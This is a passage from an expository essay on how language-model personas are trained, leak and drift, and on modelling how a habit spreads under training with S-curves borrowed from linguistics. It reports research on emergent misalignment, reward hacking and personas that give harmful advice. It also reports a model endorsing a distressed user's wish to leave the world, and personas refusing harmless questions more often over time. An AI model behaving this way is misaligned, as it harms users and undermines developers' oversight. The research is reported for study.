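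The method needs no extra training steps, but someone has to find the clean examples. Examples with the unwanted trait increase leakage substantially if they are sorted as clean, while clean examples under the inoculation prompt do little damage, so it is safer to leave doubtful examples inoculated. The researchers built their clean and mixed answers in matched pairs, and real data will be harder to sort. The model also still showed the unwanted trait when asked to. Replacing up to half of the mixed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened the trait under that prompt roughly in proportion.

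An approach that requires more training marks the boundary with a new token. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added such a token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they taught the model that AI systems may misbehave in the context this token names and nowhere else. They then trained the model on risky advice with the token in every system prompt. Because the token had no earlier meaning, they hoped ordinary prompts would not resemble it.

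Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not gone through the midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German, still spread. But the midtraining used 300 million tokens of specially written documents and another 300 million of old pretraining text, while ordinary inoculation left less risky advice and about the same amount of broad misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues had used 64 rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so inoculation's success here did not depend on one wording. This counts somewhat against the view that inoculation is mostly conditionalization.

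The token was also less isolated than intended. A prompt containing the ordinary English word behind the token's name raised risky advice from 21% to 51%, as high as without midtraining, and two words for related ideas raised it to 38% and 43%. None of these words had any effect before the training on risky advice. The approach was also sensitive to model size, failing on a 30-billion-parameter model and giving mixed results on one with 550 billion. Using 1.8 billion tokens of documents worked less well than using 300 million. In reinforcement learning, the approach was sometimes steadier than ordinary inoculation, but when the model had to give risky advice and follow formatting instructions at the same time, the misbehaviour became partly tied to the formatting instructions.

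Consistency training tries instead to make the model behave the same whether or not the training context is present. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it to three inoculated open models. They collected about 200 answers that each model gave without the inoculation prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with the prompt restored. Gautam and Shah report in a post on the work that, for models trained on dangerous sports advice, the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt fell from between 28.9% and 40.4% to near zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions only partly lowered the rate.

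The repair also worked on reworded versions of the sports prompt and on indirect prompts that never mentioned the harmful trait. None of these produced misaligned answers more than 3% of the time. After training on bad medical or financial advice, a general request to be evil still produced more misaligned answers than the other prompts. The main test used only 40 answers per model and condition, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

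This repair needs only a single pass over 200 examples that the model writes itself. However, the developer must know which prompt to neutralise, and the repair copies whatever the model does without that prompt, including any faults. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an earlier intervention, which mixes examples of self-report into the inoculated training. In GPT-4.1 this reduced the spread of misalignment from the inoculation prompt to related prompts.

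### What this implies for personas

The boundary that training puts around a behaviour is gradual, so the closer a prompt brings the model to its state during training, the more of the behaviour returns. This fits how mentions of goblins spread in ChatGPT, mostly to the personalities that resembled the Nerdy one.

The same reasoning suggests that users can bring back the habits of a retired personality. Someone who asks GPT-5.4 for a playful, nerdy mentor recreates much of the old context, and the model should mention goblins more often as the request gets closer to the original prompt. An instruction not to mention goblins might also act as a cue, since prompts with the opposite meaning brought back the Hitler persona. Researchers could test this by running the same coding tasks in Codex with OpenAI's ban, without it, and with an instruction to write plainly that names no creatures.

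## How well a persona set by a prompt holds during use

A retired personality that a user recreates with a prompt may not last. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so training cannot carry habits between personas, but habits still leak. They often leak from the default persona into the assigned one, so a model playing a vampire gradually starts to write like an assistant.

### Characters that fade in long conversations

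Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models system prompts describing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation ran for just over 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, fears and favourite food. In others, the user made requests taken from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and added the same test questions at each.

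Another model also rated the answers within the conversations from 1 to 5 for staying in character, knowledge of the character's background, and style. In the interviews, all three ratings fell significantly below their starting level only in the final rounds, but in the conversations about tasks they dropped as early as round 7 and did not recover.

The characters mostly faded towards the model's ordinary behaviour. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved from the correct profiles towards those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, the researchers also found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from ordinary ones, such as "magnificent" for the conceited hunter Gaston and "as an AI" for the model without a persona. Refusals returned too. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about causing pain at the start but refused it after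 102 rounds. However, the characters also refused harmless questions more often as the interviews went on. This is harder to explain as a return to normal, because they had refused more of these questions than the ordinary model from the start.

Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest lost some of the persona. The full conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. Few users would reach the final rounds, so a decline from round 7 matters more in practice. For example, a tutor told to teach only by asking questions might begin giving answers within a single lesson. The task conversations may exaggerate the problem, though, because they jumped to an unrelated subject in almost every round.

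### Why the prompt loses its hold

Attention decay is a common explanation for why a persona fades during a long conversation. To produce each token, a model spreads attention weights that add up to one across the earlier tokens. If it spread them evenly, a persona description of 200 tokens would receive 20% of the attention after 800 tokens of conversation and about 0.2% after 100,000. Real models spread their attention very unevenly, but the description still shares it with more and more text. Much of that text is the model's own answers, so once a few of them sound like an assistant, later ones may become more likely to sound that way too.

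Conversation length cannot be the only reason personas weaken, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that they weakened more in task conversations than in interviews with the same number of tokens. Interview questions keep referring to the persona, whereas a request for a recipe is something the default assistant would normally answer.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that reminders help a model keep its persona. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54, basing each rating on only the latest four turns. Without correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The table compares this with the results for three kinds of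 correction, which the researchers could first apply after the eighth turn.

| Correction | Reduction in the later rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full persona description repeated | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instruction about the specific symptoms that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

Repeating the description worked better than referring back to it, which is consistent with attention decay. Correcting the persona only when it had drifted was no better overall than correcting it on a fixed schedule. The 87% figure somewhat overstates how well the specific instructions worked, because another model wrote them from the same symptom ratings that Leins and colleagues used to judge success. Some of the decline may be natural, since a student who has already described a distracting day has less reason to mention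 it again. Even so, a fall of more than 70% within 14 replies shows that recent models still have the problem.

### Drift away from the assistant

The default persona can drift too. Lu and colleagues measured this with the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations. They calculated it from the average activations they had recorded for the default assistant and for each role:

*v* = average for the default assistant − average for the other characters

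A model's position on the axis is the projection of its current activations onto *v*. A high value means the model is in a state typical of the assistant.

Lu and colleagues showed that the axis affects behaviour by adding or subtracting *v* while the model writes. Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was Qwen when it was told to act as a debugger and asked its name. When they pushed it away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed it further, it called itself C-17 and prayed to the god of the code. Pushing models towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

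Three models were tested for drift in ordinary use through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B gradually took on the role of companion to a distressed user and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

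The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on steady drift away from the assistant persona. Drift can also reverse. When Qwen played a broker of inside information, it moved back towards the assistant persona as the user asked for practical explanations, and then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the attempts. This helps explain why practical tasks weakened the fictional characters so quickly.

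Lu and colleagues limited the drift with activation capping, which changes the activations *h* only when the model's position falls below a threshold τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* has length 1. If τ is 10 and the current position is 7, the formula adds 3*v* to bring the position back to 10. A position of 12 stays as it is. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Both figures may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests. Capping would probably also weaken personas that a user legitimately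 wants, because it keeps the model near the assistant whatever persona the prompt sets.

Long coding sessions may disturb the default persona more than Lu and colleagues' short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length. A model might say it had no preferences after the meaningless text but choose Python after the coding session. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the default persona. In tests based on one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the coding session than after the meaningless text.

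The change appeared early and did not build up over the session. One short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant largely reversed it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the five judges Ding and colleagues used on the wider collection disagreed even about whether the average score had fallen. Most of the 23 models were also continuing a session that Claude had written, so they may have picked up Claude's manner. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly changed. A stated preference for Python is a fault only if the developer wants an assistant without preferences.

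### Trained characters in a new task

Training a character into the weights removes the need for a prompt, but a change of task can still weaken it. One test used three small open models, with a separate version of each model for each of ten characters, such as sarcastic, remorseful and poetic. A classifier trained on chat answers tried to identify the character from the text alone. It was scored by macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the characters. Perfect labelling scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.09. On chat answers, the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model. When the same models worked as agents, with a long list of tools and a task that ended in sending an email, it scored between 0.29 and 0.55 on the text of the emails.

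The characters had learned their manner almost entirely in chat, so this looks like the conditionalization that fixed training prompts produce. But the classifier had also learned only from chat, and might miss sarcasm in an email that a person would recognise. Emails also have their own conventions, and a model writing on a user's behalf has good reason to keep its own character out of the message. Asking for the same emails in an ordinary chat would help separate the effect of working as an agent from that of writing an email.

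Some traits are also hard to detect in short practical exchanges. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) describes 100 conversations about restaurants in which a model with no assigned personality played the customer. A judge described the customer as emotionally stable in 74 and conscientious in the other 26. A customer prompted to be stable or conscientious therefore looks much like one with no persona, so it is hard to tell whether such a persona has faded.

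### How deeply a model adopts a persona

A model can keep a character's name and voice while behaving like the default assistant. In June 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 tests that measures how the model presents itself separately from how it behaves. Persona-adoption depth, scored from 0 to 1, measures how firmly the model presents itself as the character, for instance when someone tells it to stop playing the role. Value drift measures how much more harmful or misaligned the character makes the model's answers.

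The Personascope experiments gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. All the versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, a version given only example answers in its prompt refused like an ordinary assistant. A fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising material, and a version with a two-sentence system prompt gave similarly harmful advice in a villain's voice. The system prompt produced a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did. One reader doubted this finding because, in earlier research, trained and prompted characters differed considerably under adversarial questions. Personascope's questions may not be adversarial enough to reveal that difference, or larger models may follow prompts better.

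How deeply a model adopts a prompted persona also depends on the default persona the prompt has to displace. With a system prompt for Voldemort, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Haiku rarely refused questions about its identity, but often answered them as itself. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training makes the default persona harder to displace.

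A model can adopt a persona deeply without changing its values. GPT-4.1 deeply adopted the persona of the physicist Marie Curie without becoming more harmful. Another model, which had become misaligned after learning to hack its rewards, called itself Thor in all eight attempts but often slipped back into the voice of a helpful assistant. It refused all 40 harmful requests. But value drift covers only harmful changes, so a habit like mentioning goblins would not count.

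Most of these results come from eight answers per question, and the wording of the questions mattered a lot. The model playing Voldemort invented excuses for knowing about modern topics in 94% of answers to leading questions but only 55% of answers to open ones. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) hides the trait under test among hundreds of other details about a person, gives the model an everyday task, and checks what it produces instead of asking it about itself.

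### People also slip back

People change their style to suit the listener, but return to habitual forms when they are busy with something else. Fareed Zakaria, a journalist who grew up in Mumbai and moved to the United States at 17, does both. He uses many American pronunciations with American audiences and mostly Indian ones with Indian audiences. In a long extract from a 2008 interview on American television, he used the American form about 60% of the time across twelve features that differ between the two accents. At a few points the share fell to around 20%, often when he was answering an objection or adding a quick aside.

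Zakaria sounded more Indian when an American interviewer doubted him, and also when he defended a controversial view to an Indian audience. He usually spoke faster at these points too. Adapting to his listeners doesn't explain the change with the American interviewer, because it should have made him sound more American. Building an argument probably left him less attention for his accent, so the one he had learned first came through. This evidence comes from one speaker, and he sometimes seems to have used the Indian forms deliberately, for instance to voice an opinion he agreed with.

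Like Zakaria, models adapt to whoever is addressing them. A user's request for a recipe tends to bring out the default assistant voice, much as an Indian interviewer tends to bring out an Indian accent. It is less clear that demanding tasks also make models slip back. One could test this by giving a model playing Lestat a hard logic puzzle from another vampire and an easy request in the style of an ordinary user. The persona should slip more on the puzzle if difficulty matters more, and more on the easy request if the register of the request does.

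The two causes are less alike than the shared word "attention" suggests. In a person, attention is a limited capacity for doing several things at once, and Zakaria recovered his American accent within a few sentences. In a model, it is a way of weighting text, and a faded persona may stay weak until someone repeats the description. Zakaria also fell back on the accent he learned first, whereas a model falls back on a persona that developers strengthened last, in post-training.

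As a prompted persona fades during a conversation, the default persona's habits become more likely to show up and the prompted persona's habits less likely. If the default assistant mentions goblins, a model playing a sober lawyer may begin to mention them too. If the model mentions goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, the mentions should become rarer as the conversation goes on.

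## The S-curve of adoption in language and in training

A habit that training rewards becomes more common step by step, as goblin mentions did while OpenAI trained its models. In linguists' standard account of such growth in speech, a new form spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users of the old form adopt it, so a graph of its share over time is S-shaped. Many changes in language follow this pattern, but some plainly do not. Simple mathematics suggests that training should produce S-shaped curves too, though for reasons that have little to do with speakers.

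### The logistic function

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *p* is the new form's share at time *t*, *t*₀ is the moment when it reaches 50%, and *s* sets the speed. The share grows at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *s* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the form is very rare or almost universal, and largest when *p* is 50%. The curve becomes a straight line in log-odds, because ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *s*(*t* − *t*₀).

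A share of 1% has log-odds of −4.6 and a share of 99% has log-odds of +4.6, so the rise from one to the other takes about 9.2/*s* units of time. If *s* is 0.1 per year, that is 92 years. The form takes 24 years to go from 1% to 10%, another 44 to reach 90%, and another 24 to reach 99%.

With more than two variants, the one that starts out ahead may lose. Blythe gives each variant *i* a starting frequency *f*ᵢ and a growth rate *s*ᵢ, and divides by the total so that the shares add up to one:

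*x*ᵢ(*t*) = *f*ᵢe^(*s*ᵢ*t*) / Σⱼ *f*ⱼe^(*s*ⱼ*t*)

In the furniture survey, "couch" had a higher growth rate than "sofa", although the oldest Canadians' answers would have led one to expect "sofa" to replace "chesterfield". As an invented example, let "chesterfield" start at 90%, "sofa" at 8% and "couch" at 2%, with growth rates of 0, 0.03 and 0.08 per year. After 40 years "sofa" has doubled to 16% and "couch" has reached 30%. After 80 years "couch" has 87% and "sofa" is back down to 6%, although its growth rate has not changed. A tic word in a model could rise and fall in the same way if training favoured a rival word more strongly.

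### Why a new form might follow the curve

The sociolinguist William Labov explained the curve by contact between users of the old form and users of the new one (summarised in Nevalainen, 2015, *Descriptive adequacy of the S-curve model in diachronic studies of language change*). At first, users of the old form rarely hear the new one, so few of them switch. Contact peaks at the midpoint, and towards the end few opportunities to switch remain. If people meet at random and the new form has share *p*, the chance that a meeting pairs a user of each form is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 2% when *p* is 1% and 50% when *p* is 50%.

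Contact doesn't explain why the new form wins, since either person in such a meeting could adopt the other's form. Something has to favour the new form, and in 2012 Blythe and Croft compared four possible mechanisms in a computer model of a speech community. *Neutral change* (Kauhanen, 2017) lists them as pure chance, differences in how often people talk to each other, differences in how much weight speakers give to one another, and differences in how speakers value the forms themselves. Only the last reliably produced S-curves.

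If speakers imitate certain influential people and those people adopt a new form, everyone who listens to them starts to shift at once, so growth is fast from the beginning. Blythe reports that this mechanism gave a slow start only when each successive group of adopters was larger than the last by a constant factor, and he knows of no real population with that structure.

Blythe's equations model a preference for the new form itself by having a speaker who hears it a fraction *x* of the time respond as if the fraction were *x* + *f*(*x*), where *f* is zero at 0% and at 100%. The simplest such bias is *f*(*x*) = *b* · *x*(1 − *x*). With *b* at 0.2, a speaker who hears the form half the time responds as if it were 55%, and one who hears it 1% of the time responds as if it were 1.2%. The bias has little effect while the form is rare, and if all speakers use the form at about the same rate, its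 use over time follows the logistic function. A bias towards whichever form is more common would instead hold a new form back until it reached 50%.

This leaves open why a whole community would come to prefer the same form. In *Momentum in language change*, Stadler, Blythe and colleagues (2016) suggest that speakers may favour whichever form has been becoming more common. Each simulated speaker keeps two running averages of how often a form occurs, one weighted more towards recent experience. When the recent average is higher, the speaker leans towards that form. Changes then start spontaneously and follow S-shaped curves, even though neither form has an inherent advantage.

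Another family of theories places change between generations. In Yang's *Internal and external forces in language change*, children weigh two competing grammars, and each sentence that a grammar cannot analyse counts against it. Suppose the old grammar cannot analyse 15% of the sentences produced by the new one, while the new grammar cannot analyse 10% of those produced by the old one. The odds in favour of the new grammar then grow by a factor of 15/10 in each generation. Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds, which again gives the logistic function. The rise from 1% to 99% would take about 23 generations.

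So quite different theories lead to the same curve. Montero et al. (2023), in *Selective Forces in Language Change*, point out that several of them, including selection among utterances and competition between grammars, can be written as versions of a single model from population genetics. *The Logical Problem of Language Change* derives the course of a change from assumptions about learners, whereas earlier work had imposed the logistic function from the start. It finds that learning can produce an S-curve but doesn't have to.

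### Chance as a rival explanation

Kauhanen argues that neutral copying, in which learners pick up forms in proportion to how often they meet them, can produce the S-curve, despite claims that it cannot. He says earlier simulations kept the social network fixed, whereas real people are born, move away and die. When he let the network change, neutral copying consistently produced orderly changes if the community was strongly clustered into central and peripheral speakers, but rarely did so if everyone mixed with everyone.

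Random change can also look like an S-curve when data are grouped by period. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, simulated a form whose frequency changed at random. Its path was jagged, but it became a smooth S when they grouped the results into five periods, as historical linguists often do with texts.

They then tested real changes against this kind of drift. They took 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", from a collection of American texts published between 1810 and 2009. They could reject drift for only six. Four of these were moving towards the irregular form, including "dived" to "dove", which spread as cars made "drove" more common. They estimate that about 30% of the six results are false alarms. For the rise of "do" in sentences like "You do not say", they could reject drift in negative statements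 and commands but not in questions. A weak preference for the winning form can be lost in the noise, especially for rare verbs, so failing to reject drift does not rule out such a preference.

One argument against drift is that too few changes seem to fail. Stadler and colleagues discuss a neutral model in which completed changes look S-shaped when averaged together, although each one is noisy and often reverses. By symmetry, half of the changes that get halfway in this model should then fail. Stadler and colleagues think the historical record looks nothing like this, but some linguists suspect that many failed changes have been overlooked.

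### How often changes follow the curve

The best evidence for the curve comes from dated letters. Of the 14 changes Nevalainen and Raumolin-Brunberg studied in English correspondence, 12 followed an S-curve to varying extents. "You" replaced "ye" as the subject of a sentence in less than a century, while other changes took several centuries. Ten letter writers could be followed over decades as they adopted "-s" for "-th" (as in "rises" for "riseth"), and seven of them showed an approximate S-curve, or part of one, in their own usage.

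The exceptions include changes that reversed. In the sixteenth century, English writers increasingly put an unstressed "do" into ordinary statements, as in "they do know it" where we would write "they know it", but this use began to decline early in the seventeenth century. Nevalainen reports one explanation, that James VI of Scotland brought his court to London when he became king of England, and Scots speakers rarely used "do" this way. "You was" rose and fell in the eighteenth century, probably because grammarians condemned it. These reversals count against a corollary of Yang's model, "Once a grammar is on the rise, it is unstoppable", as a general law. Yang could reply that the corollary holds only while each grammar's advantage stays constant, and that a new court or a new grammar textbook may change that advantage.

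In the rate equation, a form's share falls only when *s* is negative. If whatever favoured the form disappears, *s* falls to zero and the share stays where it is. The same reasoning suggests that removing a reward for goblins would stop the reward from making them more common, but would not by itself undo the model's existing habit of mentioning them.

Denison (2009), in *Log(ist)ic and simplistic S-curves*, questions why changes should follow an S-curve and calls the pattern "rather unexpected". He notes that many published graphs have only five or six data points, enough for a jagged line recognisable as an S but hardly enough to establish a formula. According to Nevalainen, he also objects to the assumption that a change under way must finish, since old and new forms can coexist indefinitely. He thinks partial curves probably outnumber complete ones. Some are partial because the change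 stalled or reversed, others only because data are missing. If he is right, the case against neutral copying is somewhat weaker, because neutral copying predicts failed changes.

"S-shaped" is a loose term. Stadler and colleagues adopt a definition that covers any directed change without large fluctuations or reversals, and many curves that meet it are not logistic.

Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal (2017), in *Frequency patterns of semantic change*, followed 408 French words and phrases that had gained a new, more grammatical meaning, in texts from 1321 onwards. In 295 of them (72%), frequency rose at least once along an S-curve that random growth was unlikely to explain. However, 69% of the rises followed a long period in which people already used the form but its frequency barely changed. "De toute façon" ("anyway") stayed very rare for up to 350 years before its frequency rose. Most forms began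 to decline as soon as they reached their peak, without levelling off.

The study measured how often each form occurred, not its share relative to a competing form, so a decline may mean that the form lost some uses while remaining the normal choice for others. It included only forms that had acquired a new meaning, so the 72% can't be used to estimate how many new uses fail.

Feltgen and colleagues explain the long wait with a model in which an old form and a new one compete to express a concept. The new form already expresses a related concept, which gives it some support. On average its share *x* changes at the rate

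d*x*/d*t* = *P*(*x*) − *x*

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of choosing the new form when its share is *x*. If *P*(*x*) is only slightly above *x* over some range, growth there almost stops, and the form wanders at random until it gets through. Then *P*(*x*) pulls well ahead of *x* and the rapid rise begins. The logistic function has no such waiting period, since a form that follows it grows fastest, in proportion to its size, when it is rarest.

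### What the shape reveals about causes

If all changes had the same shape, the shape could not help anyone tell their causes apart. Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, found that the shapes differ, and tried to use the differences to separate imitation among speakers from pressure by an outside authority. They used the Bass equation, which comes from research on how new products spread:

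d*p*/d*t* = (*a* + *bp*)(1 − *p*)

The constant *a* is the outside pressure on everyone who has not yet switched, and *bp* is the influence of people who already have. If *a* is zero, the equation gives the logistic function. If *b* is zero, growth is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so the curve is not S-shaped.

Two of their cases fit this reasoning well. A 1996 reform of German spelling replaced "ß" with "ss" in many words, and the best fit was *a* = 0.229 per year and *b* = 0. At that rate, about 20% of uses switch in the first year and 90% within ten. No authority had comparable power over the spelling of Russian names in English, where "-ov" gradually replaced "-off" and "-ow". The best fit there was *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.099, at which the new spelling takes 93 years to go from 1% to 99% of uses.

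Most cases involve both influences, so Ghanbarnejad and colleagues calculate the fraction of adoptions due to outside pressure:

*G* = (*a*/*b*) · ln((*a* + *b*)/*a*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, *G* is 0.69, because outside pressure causes almost all adoptions while there are few people to imitate. For "spilled" replacing "spilt", the fitted values of *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.030 give a *G* of about 0.11, so imitation would account for nearly nine in ten adoptions.

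Such conclusions are fragile. Newberry and colleagues examined the same verb, "spilled", in a different collection of texts and found that drift alone could explain its rise. The Bass equation has no term for drift, so fitting it can only attribute the rise to some mix of imitation and outside pressure. The choice of method also matters. In simulations, the most accurate of three methods estimated the growth rate directly at each point on the curve, but on real texts it was so sensitive to noise that its results were usually inconclusive.

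### What reward does to a choice between two answers

Training differs from language change in that one can write down the rule that drives it. The derivation below is an illustration of the simplest case, not a published result. Suppose a model's answer contains a creature metaphor with probability *p*, and answers with one score higher by a fixed amount Δ. A single number *z*, the log-odds of the metaphor, determines *p*, and training changes nothing else. Then for any training method,

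d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) · d*z*/d*t*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears here because a model converts log-odds, *z*, into probabilities, whereas in Labov's account it comes from meetings between speakers. Methods differ only in how fast they change *z*.

**Repeated selection.** A developer samples many answers, keeps those with a metaphor 10% more often than the rest, retrains the model to match the kept answers, and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of a metaphor by 1.1, which adds 0.095 to the log-odds, *z*. Because *z* rises by the same amount each round, *p* follows the logistic function and takes 96 rounds to go from 1% to 99%. Biologists call this rule replicator dynamics.

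**Plain policy gradient.** The most basic form of reinforcement learning moves *z* in the direction that raises the average score. That average is *p*Δ plus a constant, and its slope with respect to *z* is Δ · *p*(1 − *p*). With a step size of η,

d*p*/d*t* = ηΔ · (*p*(1 − *p*))²

The product now appears twice because a model that rarely produces the metaphor rarely gets rewarded for it.

**Group-normalised rewards.** Some developers sample a group of answers to each question, subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 with a metaphor and 0 without, the standard deviation in a large group is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the previous speed of *z* by this gives

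d*p*/d*t* = η · (*p*(1 − *p*))^1.5

**Supervised fine-tuning.** Many of the persona experiments used example answers instead of rewards. If every example contains the metaphor, *z* rises in proportion to 1 − *p*, the model's remaining error, and

d*p*/d*t* = η · *p*(1 − *p*)²

All four equations give S-shaped curves, but the time is split differently between the stages of the rise. The table counts the rise from 1% to 99% as the whole rise. Its last column compares the speed of *z* when the share is 50% with the speed of *z* when the share is 1%.

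| Method | Time from 1% to 10% | Time from 10% to 90% | Time from 90% to 99% | Speed in log-odds at 50%, relative to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated selection | 26% | 48% | 26% | 1 |
| Group-normalised rewards | 36% | 27% | 36% | 5 |
| Plain policy gradient | 44% | 12% | 44% | 25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2% | 12% | 85% | 0.5 |

Of the four curves, only the one for supervised fine-tuning has a long tail. The other three are symmetrical, and someone with only a few noisy measurements could easily mistake any of them for the logistic function.

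The differences are much larger when a habit starts out very rare. Suppose plain policy gradient takes 10,000 steps to raise a habit from 0.01% to 99%. The habit stays below 1% for the first 9,800 steps or so, then goes from 10% to 90% in fewer than 30. Under repeated selection, it would pass 1% after a third of the run. The reward is the same throughout, even though the rapid rise looks as if something had changed. A sudden onset of reward hacking, for example, therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has crossed a threshold or discovered a new strategy. The long wait resembles the one in French, although here it requires no random wandering.

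With groups of realistic size, group normalisation would shorten the wait less than its equation implies. If a habit appears in 0.01% of answers and each group has eight, fewer than one group in a thousand contains an example. In all the other groups the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing about the habit from them. While the habit is that rare, *z* moves in proportion to *p*, as it does under plain policy gradient.

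The equations also show why the test devised by Ghanbarnejad and colleagues would fail on a model. The test takes a slow start as a sign of imitation and an abrupt start, like the one after the German spelling reform, as a sign of outside pressure. Reward is purely outside pressure, since the developer imposes it and no persona imitates another. Yet growth under reward starts slowly, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces, whereas a person can adopt a new spelling the day it is announced without ever having used it. A slow start that would suggest imitation in a human community therefore doesn't suggest it in a model.

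Real training is more complicated than a single number *z* can describe. The metaphor's advantage Δ may shrink once every answer is whimsical, or grow as the model learns to place its goblins better. Developers also often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which can stop the rise early. If the penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance between the two models, the habit settles where its log-odds have risen by Δ/β. With Δ/β equal to 5, a habit that starts at 0.1% would still follow an S-curve but level off at about 13%.

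### Measurements during training

There is little evidence to test these equations against. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during a model's training, as such a test requires, but reported only how the rates rose relative to each other, with no logistic fit. Zhao and colleagues' figures for goblins and reward hacking, and Dubiński and colleagues' figures for emergent misalignment, come from models that had finished training. Two points, one before training and one after, are compatible with any of the curves. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether such habits follow a logistic function during training.

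A developer could find out by plotting the log-odds of a habit against training steps. The points should lie on a straight line under repeated selection. Under group-normalised rewards, they should form a curve about five times as steep when the habit's frequency is 50% as when it is 1%. Under plain policy gradient, the curve should be about 25 times as steep. The plot could rule out some combinations of method and constant reward, but it could not identify the cause of the growth, because a changing Δ or step size can also bend the line.

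The choice of answers to average would also matter. Nevalainen describes a graph of English verbs that seems to show irregular past tenses falling and recovering over three centuries. That pattern comes from pooling verbs that changed at different speeds, with only 21 to 35 examples in each period. Pooling a model's answers about software faults and tax law could distort a curve in the same way if mentions of goblins became common in one subject long before the other.

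The early part of the curve distinguishes the methods best and is the hardest to measure. With 1,000 rollouts at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one stage of training), a habit that appears in 1% of rollouts would turn up about ten times, give or take three. At 0.01%, about nine in ten checkpoints would yield no examples. Measuring the flat start would take tens of thousands of rollouts per checkpoint, from a stage of training when nobody yet has a reason to look for the habit.

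## Whether a change advances at the same rate in every context

*Reflexes of Grammar in Patterns of Language Change* (Kroch, 1989) examined changes in English, Portuguese and French, and found that people used each new form more in some contexts than in others, but that its use grew at the same rate in all of them. Linguists now call this the constant rate effect. Kroch was testing a rule that the linguist Charles-James Bailey stated in 1973, "what is more is earlier and faster", and found it wrong about speed. A strict version of the view that a language model is one speaker with many registers predicts the same effect across the model's personas.

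### Percentages and log-odds

Whether two rates are equal depends on the scale used to measure them. One of Kroch's examples is the replacement of "have" by "have got" in British English, in plays and other texts close to speech. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Period | "Have got" for temporary possession ("I've got a new job") | "Have got" for permanent possession ("I've got brown eyes") | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
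|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1849 | 12% | 4% | 8 | 1.2 |
| 1850–1899 | 34% | 16% | 18 | 1.0 |
| 1900–1935 | 89% | 70% | 19 | 1.2 |

Temporary possession pulls ahead in percentage points, as Bailey's rule predicts, but the gap stays about the same in log-odds. Percentages are misleading here because a logistic curve is steepest at 50%, and the leading context reaches the steep part first. A logistic curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so the problem doesn't arise there.

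Kroch's claim is that every context *i* follows

ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *k*ᵢ + *s* · *t*

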